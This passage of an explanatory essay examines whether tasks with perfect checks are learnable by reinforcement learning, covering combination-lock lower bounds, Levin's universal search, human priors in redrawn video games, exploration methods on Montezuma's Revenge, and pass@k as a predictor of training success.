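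The construction is a lock with decoys. Nearly every observation is new to the learner, so it cannot build a map. Each step has four kinds of hidden state, and a restart in the first half of the task lands in each with probability 1/4. If the learner then plays the whole remaining sequence correctly, its reward is 1/2 half of the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1 or 0. If it makes any mistake, it receives 1/2 or 0 with equal probability, because the reward it loses in one hidden state equals the reward it keeps in another. A sequence with one mistake therefore gives the same distribution of rewards as a sequence with nothing but mistakes, and the learner has to guess at least half of the lock in a single attempt. Restarts in the second half don't help, since the reward is 1/2 or 0 with equal probability whatever the learner does.

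If the restarts meet a stronger condition and also cover, at a comparable rate, every state that any single action could lead to from anywhere, the number of attempts is exponential in √*H* instead of *H*, so a task four times as long only doubles the exponent. Li's method for this case cuts the task into about √*H* blocks and works backwards. It guesses at random within each block and uses what it has already learned for the later ones.

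These results are recent, and Li only sketches the proofs of the lower bounds. Li states that they were obtained through GPT 5.6 Pro, with the help of two colleagues, so others need to check them. The difficulty comes from states that the learner cannot tell apart, so the results don't conflict with the guarantee Uchendu and colleagues give for visible states. If they are correct, a perfect check and restarts from almost anywhere are still not enough to make a first success feasible.

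### When random exploration is enough

The lock is a worst case, not a typical task. Liu and Brunskill observed that many successful game-playing programs explored in very simple ways, and asked when a learner can act at random for a while, then exploit what it has found, and still need only polynomially many steps. They measured exploration by the covering length, the number of steps after which a learner acting at random has an even chance of having tried every action in every state.

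Liu and Brunskill prove that two properties together keep the covering length polynomial. First, no state's long-run share of the wanderer's time may shrink exponentially as the task grows. Second, there must be no severe bottleneck between one part of the task and another. Tasks in which every move has an equally likely counter-move satisfy the first property automatically. These include most grid worlds, in which a learner walks around a board of squares, and a standard exercise in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Liu and Brunskill also extend the argument to the video game Pong, but only to a version simplified so far that the ball's speed and the edges of the court no longer matter.

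Two corridors can have equally good checks at the goal and still differ greatly in how long a player moving at random takes to reach it. In both, the goal is fifty moves from the start and the player has two actions to choose from. In the first corridor, a wrong move takes the player back one square, and a random player reaches the goal after 2,550 moves on average. In the second, a wrong move sends the player back to the start, so reaching the goal requires fifty right moves in a row, which takes a random player about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> moves on average.

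A short solution therefore doesn't make a task reachable. The amount of progress lost to a mistake matters more. Liu and Brunskill suggest this is why the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a death returns the player to the starting point, was so hard for programs that played Pong well.

Locks are also unusual because only one sequence is correct. A programmer can write a working sorting routine in many ways, and if *M* sequences pass the check, the chance of a random success is *M* times larger. Long tasks can still behave like locks, even for a learner that is good at each step. If 99% of its choices at every step are acceptable but it can never correct a bad one, it gets through 50 steps about 60% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If it can notice and repair its mistakes, as a programmer does when a test fails, the task is more like the forgiving corridor.

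The lock proves that a fully verifiable task can still be out of reach for blind search, but how many real tasks resemble each corridor is an empirical question. Foster and Rakhlin concede that it is unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and what part it will play for systems that start from powerful pre-trained models.

### Levin's universal search

A defender of the verifiability thesis can reply with a 1973 theorem by the mathematician Leonid Levin, which seems to be the thesis in mathematical form. Levin described a single method that solves every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, provided that some program can solve it, and does so almost as fast as the best program for that problem.

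The method runs all possible programs side by side. It writes each program as a string of bits and gives a program of ℓ bits a share of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> of the computing time. No program's string is the beginning of another's, which ensures that the shares add up to no more than 1. The method checks each candidate answer that a program produces and stops at the first one that passes. If a program of ℓ bits finds and checks a solution in *t* steps, the whole search takes at most about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> × *t* steps, because that program receives one step in every 2<sup>ℓ</sup>.

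Complexity theorists treat 2<sup>ℓ</sup> as a constant, because the length of the program doesn't grow with the size of the problem it has to solve. For example, a single program can fill in Sudoku grids of any size. In practice, though, this constant can make the search impractical. Suppose a computer runs a billion steps per second and the solving program needs a million steps. The search takes about 17 minutes if the program is 20 bits long, and 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> years if it is 100 bits long, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters.

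How hard it is for universal search to open the twenty-wheel padlock depends on the length of the shortest program that produces the combination. If the owner chose the digits at random, usually no program is shorter than one that spells them out, which takes about 66 bits plus a little overhead. Since 2<sup>66.4</sup> is about 10<sup>20</sup>, universal search does no better than guessing. If the owner used the first twenty digits of π, a fairly short program can calculate them, and the search may be much quicker.

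The length of that program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for π, it might take a few bits. A command that cuts a solution from 100 bits to 20 speeds up the search by a factor of 2<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>24</sup>, even though the problem and the check stay the same. The choice of language is therefore a prior, because it determines which solutions the search tries early. If the search gives the right program a share *w* of its time, it takes *t*/*w* steps, just as a learner expects to need 1/*p* attempts for its first success. Levin's theorem shows that a quick check is enough in principle, but without a good prior, the search would take too many steps to be feasible for most programs worth finding.

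### What a failure is worth

So far a failed attempt has counted as useless to a learner without a map. One can object that people often learn from failure, and ruling out an answer does leave fewer to try. Information theory can measure how much this helps. An outcome that had probability *q* supplies log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

On a lock with 1,024 equally likely combinations, a success identifies the right one and provides log<sub>2</sub>(1,024) = 10 bits of information. A first failure leaves 1,023 combinations and provides log<sub>2</sub>(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bits, so a success provides about 7,000 times as much information. If the learner remembers every failure, the information adds up, but it takes 512 failures to gain the first bit. On the twenty-wheel padlock, a billion failures provide about 10<sup>−11</sup>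 bits.

These figures assume that the learner sees only the mark. A lock with ten steps and two actions at each step has the same 1,024 combinations, but if the learner can also see the states, it gets far more information from a failure. A learner that reaches a dead end at the first step knows that the other action is right there, which halves the possibilities and so provides one bit. A failure at the fourth step confirms three actions and corrects another, which provides four bits. The average attempt provides about two bits, so the learner needs only a handful of attempts. People who learn from failure can usually see this kind of detail, as when a cook sees that the bread didn't rise and suspects the yeast.

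A bare failure is also informative when the learner gave the answer a high probability of being right. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in 60% of its attempts, the right answer in 30% and various others in 10%. If training removes that wrong answer and leaves the rest in proportion, the model's success rate rises from 30% to 75%. Learning that an answer with a 60% probability of being right is wrong provides 1.3 bits of information, about 900 times as much as a first failure on the lock. This probably explains much of the gain that Nie and colleagues got from all-failure groups, and why it was largest in moderately weak models, which already give some right answers that become more likely when a wrong one is removed.

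Another case is a check that can reliably reject wrong answers but not reliably accept correct ones. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, give the example of checking a program with a few public tests. A program that fails any of them is certainly wrong, but one that passes them all may still be wrong. On three sets of programming problems, between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were incorrect. Ordinary training would reward these programs. Xu and colleagues only make failed attempts less likely and never directly reward the ones that pass.

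They tested two small models on five sets of problems in programming, logic and mathematics, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was truly correct. The smaller model averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after their method. The larger one averaged 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. Training on failures alone can thus work better than training on a mixture of failures and doubtful successes.

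But the method still depends on attempts that pass. Xu and colleagues multiply every adjustment by the share of attempts in the same group that passed the check, so a group in which all attempts fail has no effect on the model. They do this because pushing a model away from its failures makes other answers more likely, and a group with no passes gives no information about which answers those should be. Without this safeguard, they warn, the model may move to new failures, which training then has to suppress.

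## The case that prior knowledge does the predicting

The third view of the verifiability thesis is that most learners use what they already know to decide what to try first, like the thief who starts with family birthdays. On this view, a learner's prior knowledge predicts which tasks it will master first better than the quality of the check does. Testing this requires keeping a task and its check fixed while varying how much of the learner's knowledge applies to the task. Video games suit such a test because an experimenter can change the pictures without changing the rules.

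### A redrawn game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a browser game in which the player crosses platforms and climbs ladders to fetch a key and take it to a door. The only reward is a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key, which ends the game. Touching a pink monster, landing on spikes or falling off the lowest platform sends the player back to the start.

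Each version had 120 players, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and nobody could play twice. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but as in ARC-AGI-3, nobody told them the goal. Most versions differed from the original only in appearance. The table gives averages per player.

| Version | What changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
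|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders altered | Ladders look normal, but climbing needs alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meanings hidden | Plain blocks of colour replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden | Empty space has textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings reversed | Dangers look like coins and ice cream, ladders like fire, the key and door like spikes and enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
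| Similarity hidden | As with affordances hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden | As with meanings hidden, and decoy blocks cover every space on the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this knowledge hidden | All the visual disguises at once | 20 | 40 | About nine times the original |

An affordance is what a thing lets you do, such as stand on it or climb it. Two other versions, one with the screen turned on its side and one with the arrow keys reversed, each took about three minutes.

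In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the key and door, only 42 of 120 players did. People who recognise a key and a door can work out what the game rewards before they have earned anything, when a binary check gives no help.

Wrong knowledge can be worse than none, since players were slower with reversed meanings than with hidden ones. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards around a scene with a robot and a princess. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

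Dubey and colleagues rank the kinds of prior knowledge by how much worse players did without each. Knowing that distinct objects are worth exploring matters most, followed by knowing that things that look alike behave alike. Knowledge of objects' meanings and affordances comes next, and knowledge of how to handle particular objects comes last. Infants seem to acquire this knowledge in roughly the same order, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months.

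The ranking is less clear than it looks from the raw times, because two of the versions combine disguises. Hiding the objects added 3.4 minutes to the version that already hid their meanings, and hiding similarity added 2.9 minutes to the version that already hid affordances. Hiding affordances alone also added 2.9 minutes, and hiding meanings alone added 2.5. The order stays roughly the same, but the differences are small.

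With every disguise in place, players took eleven times as long and wandered almost at random, although the layout, the check and the shortest route had not changed. So many gave up that the experimenters raised the pay for finishing from $1 to $2.25. If the average covers only those who finished, it understates the slowdown.

### A learning program on the same disguises

The redrawn games may simply have been harder to look at. To test this, Dubey and colleagues used a learning program as a control, since the appearance of keys and ladders should not affect a program that has never seen them. The full game was too large for the learning programs of the time, so they used a smaller one. Even there, a standard method called A3C did not come close to finishing in 10 million steps. They therefore used a program with a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict.

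Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to this program. Hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues put this down to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of the screen and so treats things that look alike as alike. Even a program that starts with no experience can have a prior built into its design. (The averages cover five runs that succeeded, so they say nothing about how often the program failed.)

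A simpler comparison shows how much of the gap between people and machines such knowledge explains. Forty people finished a small game with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty needed about 6,500 when new textures disguised the objects. The curious program needed about 4 million actions with both versions. That is about 1,300 times as many as people needed on the original game, and still about 600 times as many on the disguised one.

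The disguise reduced the gap between people and the program by only a factor of two. Some of the remaining gap must come from knowledge the disguise didn't affect, such as how gravity works and what the arrow keys do. People may also remember, plan and learn from a single mistake better than the program does, regardless of what they already know. The gap is therefore a poor measure of prior knowledge. Comparing people who played different versions gives much better evidence, because their general abilities were presumably similar.

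### Minutes against hundreds of hours

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) compared human players and a program on four games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The program was an improved version of DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learns from the pixels on the screen to estimate how many points each action will bring. The 127 human players had never tried their game before and had to play for at least 15 minutes.

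In all four games, people took a few minutes to pass the score that the program reached after 115 hours of play. In three of the games, they reached the level of a professional tester who had practiced for two hours, and they did so within 15 minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates their performance, because their learning curves show each player's best score so far. People also started with a working visual system, while the program had to learn to see.

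On Frostbite and Venture, people also beat the score the program reached after 920 hours, while on Amidar and Stargunner the program ended with the higher score. Tsividis and colleagues chose the games to get this split, so it isn't evidence of how common either outcome is. But it does show that two learners can find different games easy even when the scoring is identical. If the check alone determined the order in which learners master tasks, people and the program would master the games in the same order.

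Experiments by Tsividis and colleagues with the game Frostbite seem to contradict Dubey and colleagues. The player jumps between ice floes and builds an igloo. One group played a version in which the birds, fish, crabs and clams were blurred shapes. They scored 417 points in their first game, against 356 for players who saw the normal pictures, but the difference was not significant. Tsividis and colleagues conclude that knowing about particular objects matters little, and that players rely mostly on general assumptions about objects.

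The two results conflict less than they seem to. Players of the blurred game could still clearly see the water, ice floes and igloos, and where the objects were. Knowing about birds isn't much use in Frostbite, where a bird can push a person along. Seeing a key next to a locked door is far more informative. The confidence intervals in the Frostbite experiment were also too wide to rule out a moderate effect. Both groups of researchers agree that the general assumptions matter more than the specific ones.

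Knowledge of the game itself made a large difference in Frostbite. Players who had read the instruction manual scored 1,848 points in their first game, about five times the normal score of 356, and those who had watched 86 seconds of video of someone else playing scored 1,144. Neither group had a better check on their play than the players with the normal score.

### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

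Dubey and colleagues modelled their game on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that learning programs failed at for years. Its first level has 24 rooms. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the player must do to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. Falling off a platform or touching the enemy is fatal, so a player is unlikely to earn these points by luck.

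All this takes about 300 frames, according to *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022), or five seconds at the console's normal speed. But a random player has to get every stage right, as on the combination lock, and *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) puts the rate at one reward in about half a million random steps. A person who sees ladders, a skull and a key has a fair idea of the route before touching the controls.

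The early programs scored almost nothing. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), DQN averaged 0.02 points after 200 million frames and A3C averaged 0.06. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also reports that A3C consistently scored zero after more than 200 million frames. When its developers rewarded the program for reaching places they had hand-picked in the first room, it averaged 400 points and regularly left the room.

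These programs probably had a first success. If a program acts on every fourth frame, as is usual, it takes 50 million actions in 200 million frames. A random player would find about 100 keys in that time. A program that favors the wrong actions may find fewer, as on the combination lock, but it probably finds some.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) make a similar point in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, and warn that the early failures on Montezuma's Revenge were not necessarily failures of exploration. Their baseline, a standard method called PPO with no special way of exploring, averaged 2,497 points after about two billion frames. Early programs may have occasionally found the key but learned too little from it. The game is therefore a less clear example of the first-success problem than its reputation suggests.

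### Rewards for novelty

Bellemare and colleagues gave their program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Simply counting visits to each screen doesn't work, because the program hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. They used a statistical model that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. If that probability is ρ before the program sees the screen and ρ′ after it has seen it once more, the screen's "pseudo-count" is

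*N* = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the model only records frequencies and a screen has appeared once in 100 frames. Then ρ is 1/100 and ρ′ is 2/101, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of exactly 1, which matches the true count. A better model also gives some probability to new screens that resemble old ones, so their pseudo-counts are above zero. The bonus is 0.05/√(*N* + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and falls to about 0.005 after 100 visits.

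After 50 million frames, the program had explored 15 rooms with the bonus and two without it. After 100 million frames, the program with the bonus averaged 3,439 points, and its best run reached 6,600. But the bonus wasn't enough by itself. Bellemare and colleagues had also changed how the program learned from delayed rewards, and without that change its performance soon deteriorated badly. Adding the bonus to A3C gave averages of only 143 to 1,127 points, depending on the settings.

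Burda and colleagues measured novelty in another way. A network with fixed random parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as the bonus. After about two billion frames of play, this method averaged 8,152 points, compared with an average human's 4,753. It used no human demonstrations and had no access to the game's internal memory.

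Other programs were trained on the bonus alone, without the score, so the check had no part in their learning. In the best setting, four of five runs still reached 6,700 points at their peak. The programs scored because picking up keys and opening doors leads to new rooms.

That success depends on the game. Its designers put the rewards on the way to new places, so a preference for new places helps find points. The same preference is useless on the twenty-wheel padlock, because every wrong combination is equally new and fails to open the lock. A novelty bonus is therefore a very limited prior. It contains an assumption about where rewards are likely to be, but no knowledge of keys or skulls.

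The assumption can also backfire. An older kind of bonus rewards errors in predicting what will happen next, and it averaged only 400 points in the tests by Burda and colleagues. The game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so the program could never predict whether one more step would carry it into the next room, and it ended up stepping back and forth across the boundary. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary program that watches static forever because the static is unpredictable.

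Even with the better bonus, the program rarely got through the first level. The last room is behind two locked doors, and the player has to save two keys for them instead of using the keys on easier doors that give points immediately. The program found this strategy only by luck. It earned no points on Pitfall, a jungle game with even rarer rewards.

Better learning methods in general account for some of this progress. When *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same stronger program, all of them consistently reached 2,500 points, and the old pseudo-count method reached 5,000. Researchers are still refining the bonuses. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a program given a bonus for improving its predictions reached meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while rival methods needed more than 40 million.

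### Remembering and returning

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argued in *Go-Explore* that programs rewarded for novelty lose track of promising places. Once a program has used up the novelty along a corridor, nothing draws it back to the unexplored far end. If it does go back toward it, the random moves it makes to explore may kill it on the way.

The method keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then takes 100 random actions, each usually repeating the previous one. It adds any new situations to the archive. The basic version decides what counts as new by shrinking each screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades. A second phase trains a neural network on the best routes, starting near the end of each route and working backwards, so that the network can cope with random disturbances.

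The basic version averaged 43,763 points, more than a human expert's 34,900. With some knowledge of the game, it averaged 666,474. This knowledge was the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held, which simple hand-written routines extracted from the screen.

Both figures depend on the strong assumption that, during exploration, the game has no randomness and the program can save the game's exact state and restore it later. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that many simulators allow this, but real life doesn't. The follow-up by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), *First return, then explore*, tested a version of the program that dropped this assumption and had to play its way back to each place. That version averaged 97,728 points, though it still had the knowledge of rooms and keys.

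| Method | Average score on Montezuma's Revenge | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| DQN and A3C | About 0 | 200 million frames, simple random exploration |
| PPO | 2,497 | About two billion frames |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,439 | 100 million frames, a novelty bonus |
| Average human | 4,753 | What people know already |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | About two billion frames, a novelty bonus |
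| Go-Explore, basic | 43,763 | Saved states, no randomness during exploration |
| Go-Explore, playing its way back | 97,728 | Knowledge of rooms and keys |
| Go-Explore, 2019 version with game knowledge | 666,474 | Saved states, no randomness during exploration, knowledge of rooms and keys |

DeepMind (2020) announced that another program, Agent57, had passed the human baseline on the hardest Atari games. Ecoffet and colleagues note that Agent57's tests were easier and had little randomness.

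### Knowledge and search as substitutes

Go-Explore allows two comparisons that the human studies don't. The first changes only the knowledge and keeps the game and general search method the same. The basic 2019 version completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and those 57 runs needed 640 million frames on average. With knowledge of rooms and keys, every run completed the level, after 58 million frames on average. A few facts about the game therefore made the search about eleven times faster, and more if we count the failed runs.

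The second comparison holds knowledge constant and varies the search method. Ecoffet and colleagues tested learners on a task in which a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, with a reward only at the end. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. A learner with a novelty bonus also earned none, although it used the same description of the gripper, object and doors as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves in a fiftieth of the frames. Its advantage over the novelty-bonus learner can't come from extra knowledge, though some of it may come from restoring saved states.

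Prior knowledge predicts how soon a learner succeeds if the search method and budget stay the same, but those two factors matter as well. The score counter in Montezuma's Revenge is the same for a person, DQN and Go-Explore, so it can't explain why a person gets the key in minutes while DQN scores zero after 200 million frames. Human knowledge can't fully explain success either, because novelty-driven search eventually scored without any.

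Search needs a great deal of experience to substitute for prior knowledge, however. The two billion frames that Burda and colleagues used are about a year of continuous play. Turning the basic version's routes into a reliable player took another 4.35 billion frames, or more than two years. That much play is feasible in a simulator that runs far faster than the original console, but not for a task in which each attempt takes a day.

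It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks need specific knowledge. In 2019, the basic version of Go-Explore visited 22 rooms of Pitfall and found no reward, while the version with game knowledge found all 255 rooms. These results suggested that a program couldn't learn Pitfall without being given facts about the game. A year later, Ecoffet and colleagues still gave the program no such facts but let it adjust how it shrank the screen. It averaged 6,954 points, slightly more than the average human's 6,463.

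### Games with frequent rewards

Defenders of the verifiability thesis can reply that Atari games as a group support them. Programs did well early on at games that give points often. In Pong, for example, every rally ends in a point, and DQN won by 15 points on average. A score that changes often can rank attempts, which is Wei's fifth property, so if the thesis is right, programs should master such games first.

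Published results largely support this. Bellemare and colleagues list seven games that are hard to explore and rarely give rewards. They count a program as failing if it doesn't score at least 50% better than random play. By that low standard, DQN failed on three of these seven games and on seven of the other 53. The human averages in the table, taken from Ecoffet and colleagues, show that a program could pass without playing well.

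| Game with rare rewards | DQN | A3C | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.6 | 0 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 43 | 205 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.02 | 0.06 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −84 | −9 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 70 | 95 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 806 | 2,157 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 55 | 0 | 1,187 |

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the check doesn't matter. The distance between rewards is part of the game's design, and in Montezuma's Revenge even a perfect player has to take hundreds of steps between some of them. The reply also explains why programs with no human knowledge learned some games so much sooner than others, which human knowledge can't explain.

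But frequent feedback helps only if it steers a program toward success. Pitfall takes away points for many ordinary mistakes and has just 32 rewards spread over its 255 rooms. Ecoffet and colleagues describe programs that learned from the penalties to stand still or pace near the start. A defender could say that such a score fails Wei's low-noise requirement, though it measures what the game's designers wanted.

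How often rewards arrive depends partly on which learner is playing. In Freeway, the player has to get a chicken across a busy road. DQN averaged 30.6 crossings, as good as a person, while A3C averaged none under the same scoring. With a novelty bonus, A3C reached 27. A program that only presses "up" gets the chicken across repeatedly, whereas one that presses "up" and "down" equally often mostly stays near the kerb. DQN may simply have started with more useful behaviour.

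## Whether reachability can be measured before training

If developers could find out whether a task is within a model's reach only by training the model and seeing whether it learns, adding reachability to the thesis would not improve its predictions and might make it circular. The most direct evidence that reachability can be measured in advance comes from the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, who wrote every game their models learned from.

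### Counting successful groups

In each game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. For the locked chest, the tools are the key and the hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. If the lock has changed, only the hammer works. Every failure looks the same, so the player can't tell a jammed key from a changed lock.

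If 5% of locks have changed and the key has failed *k* times, the chance that this lock has changed is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2<sup>k</sup>). That is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one move left, the hammer is the better choice once this chance passes 44%, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches.

Two scripted players produced the training games. One switched tools about as often as the evidence warranted. The other kept using the key until it had failed four times, when switching was too late to matter. The mix of the two players determined how often the games showed a timely switch.

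The models imitated the games they were trained on. When all the games came from the first player, the models gave the hammer a 56% probability after two failures, and reinforcement learning raised this to 77%. When timely switches were rare, reinforcement learning could make them rarer. With one switch in 23 decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch, but with one in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. The key still won most games, so training reduced the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half.

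Each of the nine test rules paired an obstacle with its usual tool. Nearly every run learned to switch for either all of the rules or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some.

To predict which runs would succeed, the researchers used the model from before reinforcement learning to calculate *q*<sub>i</sub>, the chance that one attempt at problem *i* would switch in time and win. With the pass@k formula, they converted this into the chance that a group contains at least one such win, then added up these chances over every group in the planned run to get the expected number of successful groups. Over 400 runs, the chance of learning was 10% when this number was about 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was about 80.

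The number of attempts predicts learning less well. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned when the attempts were in groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. The runs with large groups found the hammer about as often, but their wins were concentrated in fewer groups, and a second win in the same group added little.

The count also suggested that the rare switch was out of reach only because the models had too few attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues went back to the models that had seen one switch in 232 decisions and gave them four or eight times as many attempts. Based on the count, 15.1 of 20 runs were expected to learn, and 15 did. For a switch ten times rarer still, a run would need about 40 times the original number of attempts to have an even chance of learning.

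The researchers made that prediction from a curve fitted to all 400 runs, which seem to include these 20, so the match is slightly weaker evidence. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so 20 runs can't have changed it much, but a stricter test would have fixed the curve before looking at these runs.

In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching to it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues think that the model learned a general skill, trying the other tool after the usual one fails, and that success on any rule strengthened it. A problem the model never solves may therefore be reachable if it sometimes solves others that need the same skill. The researchers knew which problems shared a skill in the puzzle world, but nobody has such a list for mathematics or programming.

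### How far the count carries over

The threshold of 35 holds for one small world and one training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the recipe in twelve ways and found that the number of successful groups always predicted learning better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. But the number of successful groups required changed, and a run with a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step, needed two to three times as many. A formula fitted across the recipes could predict results for a new recipe between those already tried, but it failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes.

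The count can also be too pessimistic, because it uses the starting success rate, which can rise during training. In one comparison, the count predicted that about six in ten runs would succeed, regardless of how many times each problem appeared. Six of the ten runs learned when each problem appeared once, and all ten did when each appeared 32 times.

Nobody yet knows whether the count works for a real pre-trained model, whose knowledge comes from ordinary text. The researchers tried OLMo-3-7B, a public language model with seven billion parameters. It behaved as expected on single decisions but won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because its replies were often not valid moves. They judged it too unreliable to train on the puzzles.

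Their way of finding *q* would be hard to copy, too. The winning switch could be as rare as 1 in 100,000 decisions, so sampling would almost never have shown it. Instead, they read the probability of the hammer directly from the model. They could do this because they knew that the hammer was the right answer and that only a few moves were valid. A mathematics problem, however, has a vast number of acceptable solutions. If a model gives each piece of one particular 500-piece solution a probability of 0.8, the whole text has a probability of about 10<sup>−48</sup>, even if the model solves the problem half of the time with differently worded solutions.

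### What sampling can tell

Another way to measure reachability is to let the model try the problem many times and count successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After a thousand failures in a row, we can conclude only that *p* is probably below 0.3%, so the true success rate could still be 1 in 10,000, one in a billion, or zero.

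A single success also leaves the success rate very uncertain. One success in 30,000 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400.

These limits are less serious for a developer with a fixed budget. Suppose, for illustration, that 35 successful groups gave even odds for a language model as well. At *p* = 1/10,000, a group of 16 attempts contains a success with probability 1 − 0.9999<sup>16</sup>, or 0.0016. The run then needs 35/0.0016, or about 21,900 groups, which is about 350,000 attempts. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates, alongside the number of attempts in a test that would probably find at least one success.

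| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 16 needed | Attempts needed for training | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 236 | 3,800 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21,900 | 350,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2 million | 35 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.2 billion | 35 billion | 3 billion |

For any small success rate *p*, the test takes about 9% as many attempts as the training. A developer with a budget of 350,000 training attempts doesn't need to know whether *p* is one in a million or one in a billion, because both are too low. If 30,000 test attempts produce no success, *p* is probably below 1 in 10,000 and the run has worse than even odds of succeeding. Forecasting which tasks AI will learn over several years is harder, because budgets grow and each new model starts with a different *p*.

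A developer can spread the test attempts over many problems, but the average success rate may then be misleading. Suppose a model solves one problem in a thousand with probability 0.1 and never solves the rest. Its average is also 1 in 10,000, but because the successes bunch together, the same 21,900 groups would contain only about 18 successful ones, all on the same problem.

### pass@k as a predictor

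In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on language models trained on ordinary text. They trained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and saved copies called checkpoints along the way. They then applied reinforcement learning to the checkpoints. One checkpoint, trained on only 4 billion tokens, solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, at the first attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%.

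Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the starting pass@k, which takes little compute to measure, as an indicator of whether training will work. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because developers want to predict the gain from training, and a model that starts ahead would also finish ahead if every model gained the same amount.

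In their own comparison, a model with four billion parameters started with higher scores on MATH than the smaller model but didn't gain more from reinforcement learning. When they added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's training data, its gain became much larger. This supports the view that prior knowledge predicts much of the gain, and it suggests that the kind of knowledge matters in a way that a starting score doesn't fully capture.

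Chance also affects whether training works. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved and others failed, although they differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws. The training scores didn't show which runs would fail. In one pair of runs they were almost identical, but one model improved greatly on GSM8K while the other barely improved its first-attempt score and did worse on pass@32. The failed run's score on held-out problems levelled off at 10%, which it earned just for using the right answer format. The published results for the early checkpoints come from runs that worked, so the rise from 2% to 18% is possible, but a developer shouldn't count on it. Because the two runs in the pair started from the same checkpoint, measuring that checkpoint could at best have given the odds that a run would succeed.

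Bansal and colleagues also compared groups of 5 attempts with groups of 64 on easy and hard problems. Both sizes led to similar final scores, but the small groups needed much less computation, especially on the hard problems. This agrees with the result from the puzzle world, where many small groups worked better than a few large ones.

### pass@k as a ceiling

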